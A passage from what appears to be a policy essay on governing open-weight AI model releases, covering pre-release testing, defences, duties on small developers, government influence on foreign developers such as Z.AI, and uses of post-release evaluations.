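| Public testing and legal protection | Days to months per model | Full once the weights are public | None | Helpful |
| Stronger defences | Weeks for some software, years for hospitals and biology | Does not depend on the developer | None | None |

The scaled duty would be hardest on a small developer whose model turned out to be unusually capable in one field. Exempting the company would be a mistake, since its size doesn't affect what others can do with the weights. A public institute could run the expensive tests for it, which is one reason to build the testing teams before passing the law.

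Governments' ability to influence foreign developers matters more than usual here because so many of the leading open-weight models come from China. European or American officials could not have made Z.AI extend its two-week hold, but they could have asked for early access to GLM-5.3 and published their findings before 28 August. Z.AI might have listened, since it had already delayed the release for safety reasons.

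Once a model's weights are public, a testing period and the developer's release conditions are no longer useful for that model. A late evaluation can still guide users, as Concordia AI's did for V4 Pro 0813. A repository can add the results to the pages for the model and its modified versions, and a cloud company can tighten its filters the same day. Software companies can run the model against their own code and fix the flaws it finds.
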